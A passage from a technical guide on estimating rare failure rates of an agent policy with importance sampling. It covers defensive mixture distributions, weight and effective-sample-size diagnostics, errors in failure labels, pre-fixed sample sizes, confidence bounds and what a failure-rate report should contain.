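The usual protection against a neglected kind of failure is the defensive mixture mentioned earlier, which Hesterberg (1995) set out in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If the evaluator uses π for the whole run with probability λ and μ otherwise, the weight of a run h is

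W = Pπ(h) / (λPπ(h) + (1 − λ)Pμ(h))

and can never exceed 1/λ. The evaluator must use this formula for every run, whichever policy produced it. Weighting μ's runs against μ alone would remove the cap. Unlike V-trace's truncation, the cap causes no bias, because it comes from changing how the evaluator samples and not from altering the weights afterwards.

Hesterberg usually sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. He also recommends fixing the number of runs from each policy in advance, which gives a lower variance than choosing a policy at random for each run. Since no weight exceeds 1/λ, matching the accuracy of plain counting never takes more than about 1/λ times as many runs, however bad μ is.

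With λ = 0.1, the weight of a run with three safe actions falls from 7.76 to 4.63. But the fault still occurs only about twice in 10 million runs, and has a 12% chance of not occurring at all. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 116 million runs, more than twice the 51 million that plain counting needs. No choice of actions can make the fault more common than one in a million, so an evaluator who suspects it should raise its probability in the simulator instead.

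An evaluator who doesn't suspect the fault can still use the runs of π to put an upper limit on how common it could be. If m runs of π contain no unfamiliar failure, the combined rate of all such failures is below 3/m with 95% confidence, by the same rule as for any test without failures. Ten million mixture runs include a million runs of π, which gives a limit of 3 in a million, while three thousand include only 300, which gives a limit of 1%. The evaluator has to list the familiar kinds of failure beforehand, because it is otherwise too easy to count a new one as familiar.

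Corso and colleagues' survey of safety validation gives two grounds for deeming a system safe: adequate exploration that finds no failure, or a failure probability below an acceptable threshold. A low importance sampling estimate can support the second only with some of the exploration that the first requires. In the example, "about 1 in a million from risky actions, and less than 1% from anything else" is a fair summary of 3,000 mixture runs, and the 1% bound matters more to the decision.

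If the evaluator knows of several ways to fail, μ should cover each of them. Hesterberg studied the chance that a power company would run out of oil during a three-month winter, which was about 0.3% in his model. Demand could exhaust the stock in any one month or combination of months. He notes that with a single shifted distribution, the weights have no upper limit even among the shortages, and that the evaluator may not see this in the recorded weights if no run came from the part the distribution neglects. Both designs he compared drew half their runs from the natural distribution. Drawing the other half from a single shifted distribution made the estimate of the shortage probability about 12 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, while using a separate distribution for each of the seven combinations of months made it 55 times as efficient.

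For some systems, we can estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, which is more useful than a list of possible problems. Arief and colleagues assume that making a failing test more extreme can never turn it into a success. For example, if a car stops in time at some speed on a wet road, it also stops in time at any lower speed on a drier one. Each success therefore implies that milder tests would succeed too. The method trains a neural network to separate failures from successes, then adjusts its threshold until the network classifies a test as safe only if this rule proves it safe. The remaining tests include every failure, so their estimated total probability is an upper bound on the failure rate, apart from sampling error. If the network separates failures from successes poorly, the bound is looser but still valid. The fault in the three-step example violates the assumption because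 it occurs when the agent has taken no risks.

### Checking the weights

If μ can produce everything that π can, the weights have an expected value of 1, so a reviewer can check whether their average is close to 1. In 3,000 runs of the original three-step example, the average should be 1 give or take 0.05. If every logged ratio were 10% too high, the average would be about 1.33, far enough from 1 to make the error obvious.

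An error confined to the failing actions is much harder to find by checking the average weight. Suppose the software records π's probability of a risky action as 0.02 instead of 0.01, but records the safe action's probability correctly. The average weight rises only to 1.03, which is within the noise, but the estimated failure rate is eight times too high. The failing runs contribute almost nothing to the average because their weights are so small. A reviewer should therefore recompute the action probabilities for a sample of failing runs, preferably with separate code.

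An estimate can also be correct when the average weight is far from 1. The ideal μ in the original example always takes the risky action, so its weights average one in a million, yet the estimate is exact. A defensive mixture covers the actions μ never takes, so its average weight should always be close to 1.

Many evaluators also report the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², but it can be very misleading for a failure rate when computed from all runs. The table shows four behaviour policies in the original example, each run 3,000 times. The true failure rate is one in a million.

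| Behaviour policy | Effective sample size | Likely estimate, per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| π itself | 3,000 | 0 |
| Acts riskily half the time | About 400 | 1, give or take 5% |
| The same, but never takes a third risky action | About 400 | 0 |
| Always acts riskily | 3,000 | Exactly 1 |

The second and third policies have the same effective sample size, about n/7.5, because nearly all of the weight is on safe runs, which are equally probable under both policies. Adding the environment fault wouldn't change the effective sample size. A run with three safe actions has a weight of 7.76 whether or not the fault occurs, so no statistic computed from the weights alone can show that the fault is missing.

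For a failure rate, the relevant comparison is between μ and the distribution of π's failures, as Beh and colleagues stress. The reviewer should compute the effective sample size from the failing runs only. In 3,000 runs of the second policy it is about 375, the number of failures, because they all have the same weight. Calling this number F, the computed relative error is exactly

√(1/F − 1/n)

which gives 4.8%. A value of F far below the number of failing runs means that a few heavy failures make up most of the estimate. Beh and colleagues also show that the expected number of failures in the sample has to keep growing for the estimate to be reliable, so a report that rests on three or four failures is weak whatever their weights.

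Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest another diagnostic, the largest weight's share of the total. Averaged over repeated samples, this share should be small (below 1%, say). They also give a case where the diagnostic fails. Suppose π picks one particular number out of a million about half the time and otherwise picks evenly, while μ always picks evenly. A thousand draws from μ will almost certainly miss the special number, and every weight will be 0.5. The largest share is then 0.1% and the effective sample size is 1,000, so both look excellent. In this case the average weight does reveal the problem, since it is 0.5 instead of 1.

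### Errors in the failure labels

Suppose a classifier labels the runs and wrongly marks one harmless run in 10,000 as a failure. The weights don't correct wrong labels, and almost all of π's runs are harmless, so the expected estimate rises by about 0.0001. In the three-step example, that increase is 100 times the true failure rate.

In a small test, the error shows up irregularly. About 2,600 of 3,000 runs under μ are harmless, and the classifier has a 77% chance of flagging none of them, in which case the estimate looks fine. But it has a 14% chance of flagging at least one run with no more than one risky action, which makes the estimate over 25 times too high. A single flagged run with three safe actions has the same weight as 970,000 genuine failures. The estimate settles near 101 in a million only in much larger tests.

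False alarms that matter are easy to look for because they have large weights. The evaluator can sort the failing runs by weight and have a person examine the heaviest first. If a heavy run is harmless, removing that single run may change the estimate by orders of magnitude. If it is a genuine failure, it is probably of a kind that μ samples too rarely, and the evaluator should redesign μ and run the test again.

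Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't work at these rates, because the evaluator would need to know the false-alarm rate to within 0.1% of its value to keep the error in the failure rate to no more than 10%. A better classifier helps, but keeping the bias below 10% requires a false-alarm rate below one in 10 million, and demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes 30 million harmless runs without a false alarm. Applying a second classifier to every flagged run would reduce the false-alarm rate to one in 100 million if the two classifiers made mistakes independently. Two language models acting as judges may well make the same mistakes, so a fixed rule, such as checking whether a particular file still exists, is preferable where one is available.

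Missed failures distort the estimate less. If a classifier misses a tenth of genuine failures of every kind, the estimate is 10% too low. The evaluator can measure that share from a few hundred runs, because failures are common under μ. But if the classifier misses one kind of failure entirely, the estimate leaves that kind out, just as it would if μ never produced it.

The choice of μ also affects how much false alarms matter. If every run from μ fails, there are no harmless runs to mislabel as failures. A defensive mixture, which adds runs from π to protect against missed failures, includes harmless runs again, so the evaluator needs more reliable labels.

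### Fresh runs and a fixed stopping point

Hesterberg gives another reason to fix μ before collecting the runs for the estimate. He warns that choosing the sampling distribution to minimise the variance estimated from runs already collected leads to bias, especially if the evaluator searches a flexible family of distributions. At the extreme, the search would find a distribution that produces only those runs.

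Running several tests and keeping the one with the smallest computed error has a similar effect. In the earlier case of an agent that also failed from a new kind of start, 37% of samples missed that kind of start and gave half the true rate, with a computed relative error of 14%. When a sample includes one failure from such a start, the computed error is about 50%. An evaluator who runs ten tests with different random seeds and keeps the one with the smallest error will 99% of the time choose an estimate that is half the true rate.

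Stopping as soon as the standard error looks small is risky for the same reason. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the computed variance will very probably fall below it by some sample size that does not depend on how much π and μ differ. No fixed sample size guarantees an accurate estimate for every π and μ, so a small computed variance is necessary but not sufficient. The sample size in the theorem is extremely large, but the problem is easy to produce in practice. In one of their examples, each run is 100 coin tosses, μ is a fair coin and π lands heads 70% of the time. The computed standard error of the average weight stayed fairly small in samples of up to a million runs, but it did not reflect the actual error. The evaluator should instead set the number of runs in advance and report whatever result they give.

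### Confidence intervals

The standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 computed standard errors. In the example with the environment fault, 3,000 runs of μ give an interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 failures per million, which excludes the true rate of 1.97. The interval relies on the sample being large enough for the average to be roughly normally distributed. A sample that is missing a few very large weights is too small for that.

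Some confidence intervals don't need this assumption. *Mechanizing Soundness of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Yeager, Moss and colleagues, 2022) uses a computer proof system to verify that the ordinary estimator is unbiased under the support condition, and that Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid confidence interval for it. The proof covers discrete actions, continuous actions and mixtures of the two. It doesn't show that a given program implements the method correctly, which the paper leaves to future work, so the weights still need to be checked.

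For a failure indicator, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate below

p̂ + b√(ln(1/β)/(2n))

with confidence 1 − β, where p̂ is the estimate and b is the largest weight that any run could have. In the three-step example b is 7.76, so 3,000 runs give an upper limit of about 17% at 95% confidence. The statement is true but useless, because the inequality takes no account of how little the observed values varied.

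*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* shows how to use the observed variance without assuming a normal distribution. The method uses a defensive mixture in which a share α of the runs comes from the learned distribution, so the cap on the weights is 1/(1 − α). With N runs, V̂ as the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W_max as the cap, the failure rate is then below

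p̂ + √(2V̂ ln(2/β)/N) + 7W_max ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

with confidence 1 − β. The middle term shrinks when the learned distribution fits the failures well. The last term allows for heavy failures that the sample may have missed, and it depends only on the cap, the confidence level and the number of runs.

In the paper's quadrotor test, the controller had to keep the aircraft within a range of heights, and 100 million ordinary runs gave a reference failure rate of about 0.0137. A million mixture runs gave an upper limit of 0.0138 at 99.9999% confidence, about 0.0001 above the reference rate. Counting failures in ordinary runs gave a limit of 0.0143, about 0.0006 above it. The mixture limit was still valid even though the learned failure region missed some of the actual failures, because α was only 0.15 and the other 85% of the runs came from the natural distribution.

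The same formula gives much weaker results for rare failures. With 10% of runs from π, the cap is 10, and at 95% confidence the last term alone is about 86/N. For 3,000 runs that gives an upper limit of 2.9%. Reducing the term to one in a million takes 86 million runs, while plain counting reaches that limit after 3 million runs without a failure. A better inequality could narrow the gap only a little. A failure with a weight close to 10 that occurs once in a million mixture runs adds almost 10 in a million to the true rate, and no test much shorter than a few million runs can rule it out.

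A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of any claim that a few thousand weighted runs prove a rate of one in a million. Such a claim must rest on some knowledge of how the system can fail, like the rule about milder tests that Arief and colleagues use. The quadrotor guarantee also requires a μ fixed before the final runs, exact probabilities under both distributions, and error-free labels.

### Comparing with a failure common enough to count

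The evaluator can test the whole procedure on an event that π produces often enough to count directly. In the three-step example, π begins with two risky actions once in 10,000 runs. A million runs of π would contain about a hundred such cases, and the weighted estimate from μ should agree with that count to within about 10%. A larger difference would suggest that the recorded probabilities are wrong or that the simulator used for π differs from the one used for μ.

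Another option is to make the system fail more often. If π acted riskily 10% of the time, it would fail once in a thousand runs, and 100,000 ordinary runs would be enough for a comparison. This tests the failure labels as well as the first two steps, but it changes π, so it cannot detect a mistake in the probabilities recorded for the real system, and both checks are worth doing.

Agreement on a common failure does little to rule out errors that matter only when failures are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000 would raise the rate in the weakened system from 0.001 to about 0.0011, a difference that 100,000 runs could barely detect. The environment fault would add less than one in a million, too little to notice. The comparison tests the arithmetic and the software, but the evaluator still needs to run π and inspect the heavy failures.

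### What to report

A report of an estimated failure rate should contain:

- the exact version and settings of the system under test, the natural distribution of its inputs and where that distribution came from
- the definition of a failure, the method of labelling, its known error rates and the result of checking the heaviest failures by hand
- the behaviour policy, the share of runs from π, and confirmation that the evaluator fixed both, along with the number of runs, before collecting the final data
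- the estimate from uncut weights, its interval and the assumptions behind that interval
- the number of failures of each kind, the effective sample size among them and the largest share that any one run contributes
- the average weight over all runs, with its standard error
- the number of runs of π itself and the upper limit they give for unfamiliar failures
- the comparison with direct counting on a more common failure
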